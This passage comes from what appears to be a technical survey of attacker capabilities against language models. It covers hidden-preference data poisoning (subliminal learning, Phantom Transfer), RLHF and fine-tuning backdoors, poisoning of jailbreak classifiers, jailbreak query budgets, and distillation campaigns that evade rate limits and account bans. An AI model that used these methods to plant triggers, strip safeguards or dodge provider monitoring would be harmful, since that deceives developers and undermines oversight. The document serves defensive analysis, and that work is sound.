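Almost any number is an acceptable continuation of a random list, so a reviewer would find no wrong targets. Tang and colleagues found that part of the signal is how often each number occurs. They replaced the numbers in an ordinary model's lists with random draws that matched the biased teacher's frequencies. The new lists carried 40% to 92% of the preference in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the teacher's internal activations. Removing that direction from the training data prevented the transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the student may also pick up traits related to the teacher's, so testing for one preference can miss part of the effect.

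Researchers disagree about how much an attacker could rely on this. Nief and colleagues trained students on 10,000 lists and found the effect fragile. When the test used the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) as the training, one student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. With an empty system prompt, the figure was 12.9%. The effect also depended on the size of the LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that many people train instead of the whole model, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. They conclude that it is an artifact of LoRA.

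Tang and colleagues have since produced the effect in a 160-million-parameter model while training all of its weights, so LoRA isn't necessary. They also transferred it between models with different starting weights, training data and designs, which the original researchers had not managed with number lists, but the effect was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students beat every control student, by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When they came from different families, only 14% did, by a median of 2.5 points.

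*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) removes much of that weakness by using ordinary language instead of numbers. The researchers started from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 requests such as "Explain what an API is." A teacher model answered them under instructions to be brief and to feel warmly towards a chosen entity (Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom). The researchers then used about 100 search patterns per entity to remove any reference to it. A second model, which had a description of the attack, rated every answer three times, and the researchers discarded any answer that received a rating above zero. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching concise replies.

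They trained four student models on the result and asked each 50 questions about its favourite things. Students trained on clean data almost never named the chosen entity. After training on poisoned data from a Gemma teacher, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of the relevant answers and Catholicism in 64%, even though the teacher and student come from different companies. Llama 3.1, in which Nief and colleagues could not produce subliminal learning, reached 74% for Reagan.

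The attack survived 11 defences that work on the data. One was only a control that deletes 10% of the examples at random, but some of the others were stronger than any real defender could manage. No filter based on word counts or a judging model caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when it was given the attack's method and target. The same kinds of filter caught every poisoned example in a more conventional attack that used a conspicuous trigger word.

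Another defence had a model paraphrase every answer, which changes all the targets. It weakened the attack without stopping it:

| Entity | GPT-4.1, 10% of data deleted at random | GPT-4.1, all answers paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan | 80% | 60% |
| Catholicism | 64% | 44% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 44% |
| Stalin | 33% | 8% |

Paraphrasing did better for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, where the rate for Reagan fell from 78% to 24%. A classifier trained on actual poisoned examples cut that model's rate for Stalin to zero but left the rates for the other three entities at 34% or more.

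Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations between turns of phrase and entities, so teacher and student link the same faint slant in wording to the same entity. Among the few answers that the judge removed from the British dataset was a party list that included "bin liners", which the paraphrasing model would have changed to "trash bags". The idea is also supported by the stronger effect of requests that leave more room for style. A student trained on a dataset of 5,000 open-ended requests named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for 5,000 moderately open requests. However, an attempt to reproduce the effect by steering the teacher's activations mostly failed, so the mechanism behind the number lists may not explain this attack.

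Most of these datasets were entirely poisoned, and success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. With open-ended requests, 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 did as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors. A version with a trigger, in which hints of Reagan brought out a liking for Catholicism, used 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples. The study did not test whether human reviewers could spot the poisoning.

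*Winter Soldier* hides the target in a different way, and in pretraining. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, wanted to help the owner of a dataset prove that somebody had trained on it. The owner picks a secret prompt of random tokens and a secret random response, and neither appears in the data. The owner instead writes poison text whose effect on a model's weights resembles the effect of learning the secret. In symbols, they look for a text x that maximizes

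cos(∇L(secret), ∇L(x)),

where ∇L is the change in the weights that training on a text calls for and the cosine measures how closely two such changes point the same way. This is gradient matching again, applied to text.

They trained models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on data containing the poison. They tested for the secret by checking whether its tokens were among the model's 20 most likely predictions, which would happen by chance for about 0.04% of tokens. With fewer than 0.005% of training tokens poisoned, the 1.4-billion-parameter model's result had a probability below 10⁻⁵⁵ of arising by chance. Scores on standard benchmarks did not change significantly. This is a sensitive test for a dataset's owner, but an attacker would need a much stronger result, since a model can rank a token in its top 20 without outputting it.

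To craft the poison, the owner needs the victim's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and has to train a comparable model. The poison is gibberish, and a standard quality classifier flagged all of it. Although the secret never appears, a developer who filters for quality would remove the poison without knowing the secret existed.

### Obsolete, or in other hands

These results weaken, to different degrees, the idea that a defender can find poison by looking for wrong labels. In a clean-label attack on images, each label is right, but the defender can look for odd pixels instead. In *Winter Soldier*, the text is so strange that a defender could notice it even though the secret is missing. The poison in *Phantom Transfer* is harder to find because each answer is a reasonable reply to its request and the slant exists only across thousands of answers. In that case, examining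 the trained model worked better than examining the data. When the trained model was asked direct questions such as "What's your favourite thing?", a judging model reported that something was off in every test of the ordinary attack, against 30% for a clean model. The questions worked much less well when the attack had a trigger.

When a language model trains on raw text, label control is obsolete as a separate assumption, because an attacker who controls a document also controls its training targets. NIST's list of attacker capabilities for generative AI, which has no label limit, fits the broader argument that label control is obsolete for language models in general.

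The case is less convincing for the rest of the pipeline, where models increasingly write or grade the data that other models learn from. There, whoever generates the targets now controls the labels. That can be the model that rewrites a page or answers a question, the teacher in distillation, or the people whose preference ratings reward one answer over another. An outsider who writes a question for such a pipeline, like the spam sender, controls the input but not the label.

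A teacher that supplies the labels is also better placed to influence the student than any outsider. In on-policy distillation, Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed to the student even after they removed 43 tokens for animal names from the training signal, though far more weakly. A teacher that answers every request in a dataset also supplies 100% of the targets. *Phantom Transfer* usually ran its experiments at that share, which someone who can only comment on other people's web pages cannot reach.

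## What can a fine-tuning customer or a user giving feedback control?

A company that runs a model may let customers train it further on files they upload, and may train later versions on users' ratings of its answers. Both groups influence training with the company's permission. A fine-tuning customer can write every example in the file, which no commenter or buyer of expired domains can do. A user who clicks a thumbs-up button adds only one rating of text that the model wrote.

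### What the customer sets

In supervised fine-tuning, the customer uploads prompts together with the answers the model should learn to give, and so has both feature control and label control over every example. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide requires at least 10 examples per file and reports improvements with 50 to 100. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* requires files to be smaller than 512 MB, and Google Cloud allowed up to 10 million text examples for its Gemini 2.5 models. Microsoft also lets customers switch off training on particular answers within a conversation.

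Unlike someone who poisons a web page, the customer also chooses some of the training settings. OpenAI and Microsoft let customers set the number of passes through the data (epochs), the batch size and the learning rate. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists epochs, learning rate and adapter size. These choices can matter as much as the data. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number of poisoned examples needed varied severalfold with the learning rate, and Nief and colleagues found that adapter size affected whether a student model picked up a teacher model's hidden preference.

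Other kinds of tuning give the customer different powers. In preference tuning, the customer uploads each prompt with two answers and marks the better one, according to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model produces several answers to each prompt and the customer defines the function that scores them, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. Scores run from −1 to 1, and the customer can combine up to 16 scoring functions, including their own Python code. Google Cloud suggests a dataset of only a few dozen to a few hundred prompts. NIST's taxonomy puts fine-tuning services as a whole under model control, so it doesn't distinguish a customer who writes the answers from one who writes the rule for grading them.

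During the run, the customer sees the share of tokens the model predicts correctly and the loss, which measures how badly it predicts the training answers. Because the customer chose the text on which the loss is measured, the loss values also give the customer information about the provider's model. OpenAI and Microsoft save a checkpoint, a working copy of the model, after each epoch and keep the last three. The customer can try all three and use whichever behaves as intended.

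### What the provider keeps

The provider keeps the weights. Microsoft says customers can't download a model fine-tuned for its serverless service and that nobody else can use it. The provider also runs the training code and can refuse a file or a finished model.

Microsoft checks both the training data and the fine-tuned model. Under its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers models of the GPT-4 generation, an automatic check looks for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm in the uploaded data, and the job fails if it finds too much. After training, a second system holds simulated conversations with the new model and blocks its release if harmful answers are too frequent. Customers can't change the thresholds, but a rejection message lists the categories that failed. OpenAI also checks all fine-tuned models, according to its *Safety checks*.

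Researchers have repeatedly produced training files that pass content checks and still weaken a model's safeguards. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) collected eight such attacks and tested a different defence, an AI agent that examines the dataset, compares the model before and after fine-tuning, and gives the job a risk score. In over 1,400 audits, which also covered five harmless fine-tuned models, the agent could detect harmful fine-tuning before deployment. For a closed model, only the provider can make this comparison, because it holds both versions.

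### Which models customers can tune in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July, it dropped customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and it will accept no new jobs from 6 January 2027. In June, it listed GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano as open to supervised fine-tuning. The first two will shut down on 14 January 2027, along with every version that customers made from them.

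Google is still adding models that customers can fine-tune. Supervised tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The notes also announce the general release of three Gemini 4 models that month but don't mention tuning for any of them. In August, reinforcement tuning covered Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In May, Microsoft offered fine-tuning for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, with GPT-5 in private preview.

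Microsoft and Amazon also host models whose weights anybody can download. Microsoft's list included Llama 3.3 and gpt-oss-20b. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless model customization for Gemma 4 models* (2026) reports that Amazon added Gemma 4 to a range that already included Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. A provider's screening does little to stop an attacker who can fine-tune one of these models on their own machines. Screening matters most for closed models, and customers can mostly fine-tune only the smaller or older ones.

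### Why a poison rate says little here

A fine-tuning customer chooses how many poisoned and clean examples the fine-tuning file contains, so they can set the poison rate anywhere from 0 to 100%, whereas a commenter's poison rate depends on how much clean data the developer collected.

An early experiment used the top of that range. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reported that 10 training examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public fine-tuning service. OpenAI's minimum file size is also 10 examples, so it didn't prevent the attack. Customers can also weaken safeguards unintentionally by fine-tuning on harmless data, so a provider can't treat weaker safeguards as proof of an attack.

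A fine-tuning customer is limited mainly by the provider's checks and by how many people will use the resulting model. Dataset size also matters, mostly in the customer's favour. The customer's file changes only the customer's own copy, not the model that everyone else uses. The attack is therefore useful for getting forbidden answers, but not for reaching strangers unless the customer builds the model into a product that other people use.

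A contractor who writes part of a company's training file can influence training without being the customer, and so can a user whose ratings are used to train the next version of the model.

| Attacker | Controls | Share of the data | Who can catch it | Who uses the resulting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer who wants to break the provider's rules | Prompts, answers or grading rule, some settings | Up to 100% | The provider | The customer and the customer's users |
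| Contractor | The examples they write for someone else's file | Their part of the work | The company that hired them, then the provider | That company and its users |
| User who rates answers | Their own prompts and verdicts | Usually tiny | The provider | Everyone who uses the next version |

The amount of poison is a constraint again when the attacker is a contractor. Souly and colleagues mention infiltrated contractors as a route into fine-tuning data, but add that researchers have studied its feasibility less than that of poisoning web pages. In their fine-tuning runs on GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough. That is 10% to 18% of a 500-example file, which a reviewer could read in full, but less than 0.1% of a 100,000-example file, which a reviewer is unlikely to read in full.

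A provider's content checks give the company little protection from its contractor, because they screen for harmful material and a contractor might plant a preference for one supplier's products instead. Separating duties within the company helps more. In Microsoft's service, ordinary project members may train models but only owners may deploy them, so at least one other person has a chance to test the result.

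### What a rating can do

Developers often use human preferences in two steps, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly. A rater who controls only the preference label can only reverse the comparison, and can't write an answer or insert a trigger.

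Voting on answers gives an attacker little influence when many honest people have rated the same pair. Suppose 100 honest raters compare an accurate answer with a false one, and 90 prefer the accurate one. A reward model fitted to this pair alone would score the accurate answer higher by ln(90/10), or about 2.2. An attacker would need to add 80 votes for the false answer to bring the difference to zero, which is 44% of all votes on the pair. If nobody else has rated the pair, a single vote decides which answer scores higher. Attacks on the SpamBayes spam filter showed the same pattern.

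*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) assumes a malicious annotator who writes prompts as well as labeling the answers. The annotator puts a trigger phrase in the prompts and marks the harmful answer as the better one, so that the finished model would comply with any harmful request containing the phrase. According to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), this took at least 5% of the feedback data, which Rando and Tramèr thought might be impractical. Baumgärtner and colleagues found cases in 2024 where 1% was enough.

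The review lists the reasons for RLHF's resistance to poisoning as an open question. One plausible reason is that the poison has to survive two rounds of training. It must first mislead the reward model, and then the trigger has to appear while the reward model is being used to train the chatbot.

Either percentage is a lot of data for one person to supply. If a developer trains on a million ratings, 1% is 10,000. With a cap of 100 ratings per account, the attacker would need 100 accounts, but people can buy accounts, as Bursztein noted about spam reports.

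Ordinary chatbot users have more power than a rater who only sees finished pairs, because they write the prompt. They can't dictate the answer, but they can ask for one that contains a claim of their choosing and then approve it. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) studied an attacker who uses only prompts and votes to try to make the model repeat planted claims to other users. A judging model scored each answer from 0 to 1, looking for the false claims and for subtler signs such as an unexplained negative slant, and a score of 0.4 or more counted as poisoned. This threshold is fairly lenient, because an answer could count without the judge being confident. The attack depends on a developer who trains on votes without first checking what the approved answers contain.

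Feedback can reward bad behaviour even when the user isn't trying to poison the training data. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports a case in conversation logs where a user got a model to ignore its safety rules, then responded positively to the answers in their next message rather than through a button. A developer who treated satisfied replies as evidence of good answers would have trained the model to break those rules.

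Some older chatbots also trained on their conversations with users. According to the 2025 review, researchers who sent toxic messages to such a chatbot made it give toxic replies later, to a degree they could control. These users supplied training text as well as ratings, so their control was closer to a web commenter's than to a rater's.

### When the provider multiplies a submission

A provider with only a few training examples may use a language model to write more. Rapid Response, a method for updating the classifiers that block harmful requests, works this way. When somebody finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, a second model writes several variations and the provider trains the classifier on them. Anthropic uses the method in its safeguards, according to *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026).

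Submitting a jailbreak therefore adds text to a training set, under a label the submitter doesn't choose. Like the SpamBayes sender, this attacker can add examples to only one class, here "unsafe". But the provider turns each submission into several examples.

The effect on the attacker's share is easy to calculate. Let s be the attacker's submissions, S all submissions, C the other training examples, and k the number of variations written for each submission. The attacker's share of the training set is

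k·s / (k·S + C).

Huang and colleagues expanded 900 submitted jailbreaks into 3,000 examples and added 3,000 harmless user requests. An attacker who poisoned 18 of the 900 submissions controlled 1% of the resulting training data, compared with the 0.46% they would have controlled without expansion. Generating more variations of each jailbreak would raise this share, but never above 2%, the attacker's share of the submissions.

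An attacker can supply a much larger share of the training set when genuine submissions are scarce, which is when the method is meant to be used. If the provider had received only 100 jailbreaks and wanted 3,000 examples, it would need 30 variations of each. The same 18 submissions would then supply 540 examples, or 9% of the training set. Huang and colleagues also write that a single input can become hundreds of poisoned examples, but in their experiments each became about three.

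Even at 1%, an attack targeting professional law made the classifier wrongly block 98% of harmless questions on the subject. Averaged over five target subjects, the classifier blocked 77.8% of harmless questions on the target and 4.7% on other subjects. In a second attack, Huang and colleagues supplied only unsafe examples, none of which included a particular topic, so the classifier took the topic's presence as a sign of safety. It then missed up to 96% of harmful requests that contained this trigger. They tested Meta's classifier LlamaGuard 4, with Google's Gemini models writing the variations, rather than any company's live system.

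Huang and colleagues' attack works only if the model that writes the variations follows instructions hidden in the submission. Rewriting, which removed nearly all of Graf and colleagues' triggers, is how the poison gets in here. When Huang and colleagues replaced Gemini with a model trained to resist such instructions, the rate of wrongly blocked law questions fell from 98% to zero. They used only fixed, handwritten templates and expect an attacker who adapted to that model to do better.

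The expansion also weakens limits on what each account can contribute. If a provider accepts ten submissions per account and writes 30 variations of each, one account can supply 300 training examples, so the provider has to apply the limit to the expanded set.

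## How many queries do attackers need, and do rate limits hold them to a budget?

Per-account limits also matter at deployment, where the attacker only sends requests and does not alter the training data. Researchers usually state the query budget as a single number, such as 100 or 10,000 calls. A provider can enforce that budget only if it can tell which requests come from the same attacker.

### Attackers who can ask and attackers who can't

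Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers and sorted them partly by whether the attacker can query the target before sending the final input. Their example of an attacker without this interactive access is a malware author who can't test a file on the victim's scanner. An attacker with interactive access adapts each query to earlier replies. Rate limits, cost or fear of raising suspicion may keep the number of queries low, but some attackers face no limit, such as those who hold an encrypted copy of the model on their own hardware.

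Attackers without interactive access usually use a transfer attack. They train or download a surrogate, a model that resembles the target, and use full knowledge of it to craft an adversarial example. They then send the example to the target in the hope that both models make the same mistake. The only query is this final submission. The attack works best when the two models have similar boundaries between classes, so attackers often craft the example against several surrogates at once. The surrogate for Gmail's Magika was exact because Magika's weights were public. Transfer attacks use the attacker's own computing time, and Suya and colleagues argue that researchers should compare them at equal running time.

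An attacker with interactive access can find a useful change to the input by trial. One early method nudges a single number of the image by a small amount h in each direction and watches the model's score f:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h,

where eᵢ is 1 at position i and 0 elsewhere. This takes two queries per number. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so one complete estimate costs about 301,000 queries, and the attacker needs a new one after every step. Later attacks change many numbers at once in random directions, which gives a rougher estimate for far fewer queries, or search at random without estimating anything. The total also depends on how much detail each reply contains.

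Hybrid attacks combine the two approaches, either by taking a starting point from a surrogate or by using the target's replies to make the surrogate more like the target. A query budget is therefore a poor measure of an attacker's strength unless the threat model also states which surrogates the attacker has. In one case, Suya and colleagues found that a newer attack no longer beat an older one once they gave the older one a surrogate.

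### What counts as one query

Suppose someone has a ten-turn conversation with a language model, and every message and reply is 250 tokens long. Many APIs require the caller's software to resend the whole conversation at each turn. The exchange then counts as one conversation, ten calls or 27,500 processed tokens, depending on the unit the rate limit uses.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring attempts to jailbreak a language model by counting every response that the target generates independently, including refusals, blocked answers and any practice runs that an attack needs. Ten alternative answers to one request count as ten calls, although a rate limit on requests would count one. Calls to the attacker's own helper models are counted separately. Other researchers have proposed counting the attacker's total computation. He, Wen and colleagues prefer counting calls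 because outsiders can't measure the computation inside a closed model, and because two attacks that use equal computation may differ greatly in how much they expose the attacker to the provider.

*Fair ASR* gives attacks a separate query budget for each harmful request. An attack's success rate at a budget of B is the share of requests for which at least one of up to B calls worked. The benchmark had 200 requests, so a budget of "100 queries" in a jailbreak paper can mean up to 20,000 queries to the provider. Against Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, an attack called Best-of-N, which sends random variations of the same prompt, averaged 27.4 calls per request, or about 5,500 for the whole benchmark. Another attack, ReNeLLM, in which a helper model rewrites the request and wraps it in a scenario, averaged 2.5 calls per request, or about 500 in all.

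### Equal budgets change the rankings

He and colleagues re-ran 11 published attacks under this rule. Against the same Llama model, TAP, which uses a helper model to grow and prune a tree of candidate prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, 96.0% to 91.5%. A paper that gave one of these attacks 5 calls and the other 100 would make the second look far stronger by comparison than it is. A handwritten template that disguises the request as a coding task succeeded 62% of the time with one call and stayed ahead of Best-of-N for the first ten calls.

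Later attempts are less likely to succeed than earlier ones. If every request were equally hard and each attempt independent, a success rate of 43.5% after 5 calls would imply about 11% per call and near-certain success after 100. The 4% of requests that still failed suggest that almost no variation works on some requests.

The ranking also depends on the target. He and colleagues tested some of the attacks on three commercial models from 2025 and early 2026, allowing 20 calls per request. On GPT-5, TAP succeeded on 50% of requests and ReNeLLM on 31%, but on Gemini 3.1 Pro TAP succeeded on 12% and ReNeLLM on 54%. Best-of-N succeeded on 7% and 2% respectively. A new attack that combined the most efficient parts of the others reached 85% on GPT-5 with an average of about seven calls. A different model judged these results, so the percentages are not directly comparable with those for Llama.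 The protocol also leaves out token use, price, the labour of writing templates, and attacks that unfold over a conversation.

Seven calls is well within what an ordinary customer sends in an afternoon. A limit on call volume therefore does little to stop an attacker who has only a few harmful requests, so the provider has to recognise those requests.

### What each limit takes for granted

Usage limits are more effective against attacks that need thousands of queries than against attacks that need only a few. Each kind of limit relies on an assumption about how the provider can link queries to a person.

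| Control | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Caps calls or tokens per minute | The attacker has few accounts |
| Quota | Caps use per day or month, often by subscription tier | The attacker has few accounts and doesn't use other people's |
| Account check | Asks for proof of identity or a valid payment card | The attacker can't buy, borrow or steal an identity |
| Stateful detection | Compares each query with earlier ones and flags a series of near-copies | The attacker's queries look alike, and the detector sees enough of them together |

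Stateful detection works well against the image attack that changes one number at a time, because the attack sends 301,000 nearly identical pictures. If a detector kept a separate history for each account and raised an alarm at 50 near-copies, the attacker would need about 6,000 accounts to make a single estimate without triggering the alarm. Pooling the histories of all accounts would remove the benefit of extra accounts, but the detector would have to search far more records and would sometimes flag a picture that many innocent people had sent.

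With language models, pooling queries across accounts can reveal a pattern that no single account shows. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such prompt is unremarkable, but when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts, they look like an attempt to collect training data.

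### Campaigns with thousands of accounts

A distillation campaign, the mass collection of one model's outputs to train another without permission, needs more queries than any other attack described so far. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of running such campaigns against its Claude models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so Moonshot's average was much higher, at least 3,400 exchanges per account.

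Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It reported that the companies got access through resellers, who spread traffic over networks of accounts on Anthropic's API and on other cloud platforms. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives enough figures to work out how heavily some of them used each account.

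| Company | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | Peak day | Up to about 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273, if all went through these | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

A cap of 100 exchanges per account per day would have limited Alibaba and Zhipu but not affected Xiaomi or Moonshot. Alibaba could have maintained its peak rate under that cap by using 30,000 accounts. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026, more than nine times Anthropic's February total for all three companies combined.

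Anthropic says that when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, Alibaba's traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so correctly linking two accounts doesn't necessarily identify a single company behind them.

Queries can be as hard to link by their content as by the accounts that send them. According to Anthropic, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi took conversations that customers had with their models and sent them to Claude. These requests come from many people with different problems, so a detector that looks for near-copies will find few. Other campaigns were more visibly adaptive. One company tried over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for drawing out Claude's hidden reasoning, and then built a larger campaign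 on the few that worked.

These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and has cited the campaigns in support of export controls on chips. Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, evidence from other firms. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, also names Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu (as Z.AI), and adds StepFun. The agencies judge that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They estimate that the companies have taken billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024.

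The advisory describes further ways around the limits. Companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They sent requests through aggregators, which pass traffic to many AI providers and strip out data about the user. When a provider blocked one route, the companies' software automatically switched to another. Spreading the traffic over several providers also kept any single provider from seeing all of it.

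### Limits that don't need to know who is asking

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic measured the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted, which Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes as "10 to 100 times lower" than before. The company can count only the extraction it detects, so an undetected campaign would make the reduction look larger than it was.

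A cut of that size may still leave many exchanges. If Alibaba's exchanges had fallen in the same proportion, between 1.5 million and 15 million would have remained, and the upper figure is close to the total that alarmed Anthropic in February. Anthropic's research found that a student model can improve considerably with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

Part of the new defence still targets accounts. In *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 许 (2026) reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack. It also tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. Since 24 September, it has charged for requests blocked by its most accurate safeguards, which wrongly stop fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens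 of paid traffic.

Other measures apply to each request, whoever sends it. Attackers often edit the earlier part of a conversation to make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning, and Anthropic now prevents this on its newer models. The restriction first covered only API accounts opened after 31 August 2026, which left older accounts more useful to attackers. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, it covers all API accounts, so having a network of 20,000 accounts does not help an attacker get around it. Some honest developers have had to change their software to comply.

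### Setting the budget by an honest user

A defence can also let everyone send any query but make the replies less useful as training data. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) shows that how well this works depends heavily on the attacker's assumed budget. It uses the example of antidistillation sampling, which shifts the model's choice of words towards tokens that would harm a student model trained on them, while trying to keep the answers useful. Its designers assumed an attacker who sends each of 5,231 school mathematics problems once. Under that assumption, the defence lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by about 20%.

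Libon and colleagues separate the data budget D, the number of different prompts the attacker has, from the query budget Q, the number of calls. Q can exceed D because an attacker can repeat a prompt. They first deleted repetitive passages from the collected answers, which takes no queries and recovered much of the student model's lost accuracy. They then let the attacker retry a problem up to twice when the answer was wrong. With Q at least twice D, the student almost fully recovered at the three mildest settings of the defence. The attacker could tell which answers were wrong because the mathematics problems came with solutions. Distillers who collect open-ended answers would need another way to judge them, such as a grading model.

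They propose to derive Q from what the defence costs an honest user. If the defence makes the model err more often, people who need correct answers will ask again, and a provider can hardly forbid an attacker to do the same. Their matched-utility budget is

Q = D × (average number of attempts an honest user needs per correct answer).

If the model solved every problem 70% of the time, the average number of attempts would be 1/0.7, or about 1.4, and Q would be about 7,500. But problems differ in difficulty. If the model always solved half of them and solved the other half 40% of the time, its accuracy would still be 70%, but the average would rise to 1.75 attempts and Q to about 9,200. A stronger defence raises this budget because it makes honest users retry more. In the experiments, the matched-utility budget restored almost all of the student's accuracy at the stronger settings too. The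 test used one small teacher, one small student and one set of problems, so other defences may hold up better.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary rate limits, which a provider can't set below the needs of its heaviest honest customers. Alibaba's 860 exchanges per account on its peak day come to one every 100 seconds, which a single coding agent can sustain. The US agencies therefore advise providers to compare an account's use with what is normal for that type of account. They suggest watching for heavy use relative to the subscription price and for new accounts that go straight to their maximum, and monitoring the throughput of whole enterprises.

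### Account, organisation or market

For a jailbreak that takes seven calls, the budget describes one account, and the only effect of a ban is that the attacker has to open another. For an attack that needs hundreds of thousands of calls, it describes an organisation, whose total is roughly

Q = n × r × t,

where n is the number of accounts, r the calls each makes per day, and t the number of days an account lasts before the provider bans it. Shortening t can work as well as lowering r, and it spares honest customers. If every one of Alibaba's accounts had lasted only two hours at its peak pace, the company would have needed about 42,000 new accounts a day to keep going. Anthropic now tries to trace proxy accounts to the organisation behind them and act against all of them together, which reduces n.

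Neither measure covers an attacker who buys other people's conversations. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors who had logged users' exchanges with Claude through intermediary services. MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company with no obvious link to it. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic infers that its purpose is to harvest customers' exchanges. SenseTime sent no queries of its own to get its transcripts. The relevant number in its case is how many of Claude's replies the resellers have saved, which Anthropic can't determine from its own logs.

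## How does what an API returns change the attacker's power?

A query budget limits the number of replies an attacker gets, but a reply can be anything from a single word to several pages of reasoning. A thousand queries that return probabilities may be more than enough for an attack that would make almost no progress if each query returned only a label.

### From a label to pages of reasoning

The table runs roughly from the least detailed output to the most detailed, with side signals last.

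| Output | What one reply contains | What an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | One answer, at most 3.3 bits if there are ten classes | Find where the answer changes |
| Top scores | The likeliest few classes, with numbers | See whether a small change helped, while the class stays on the list |
| Full probabilities | A number for every class | Estimate gradients, or train a close copy |
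| Token log-probabilities | Logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens at each position | See a refusal become less likely before the text changes |
| Embedding | Hundreds or thousands of numbers that represent a text | Copy the model that makes them, or reconstruct much of the text |
| Reasoning text | The steps before the answer, often longer than the answer | Train another model on them, or see why the model refused |
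| Side signals | Response time, or the number of hidden tokens billed | Guess how long the model reasoned, or whether the provider had stored the same text from an earlier request |

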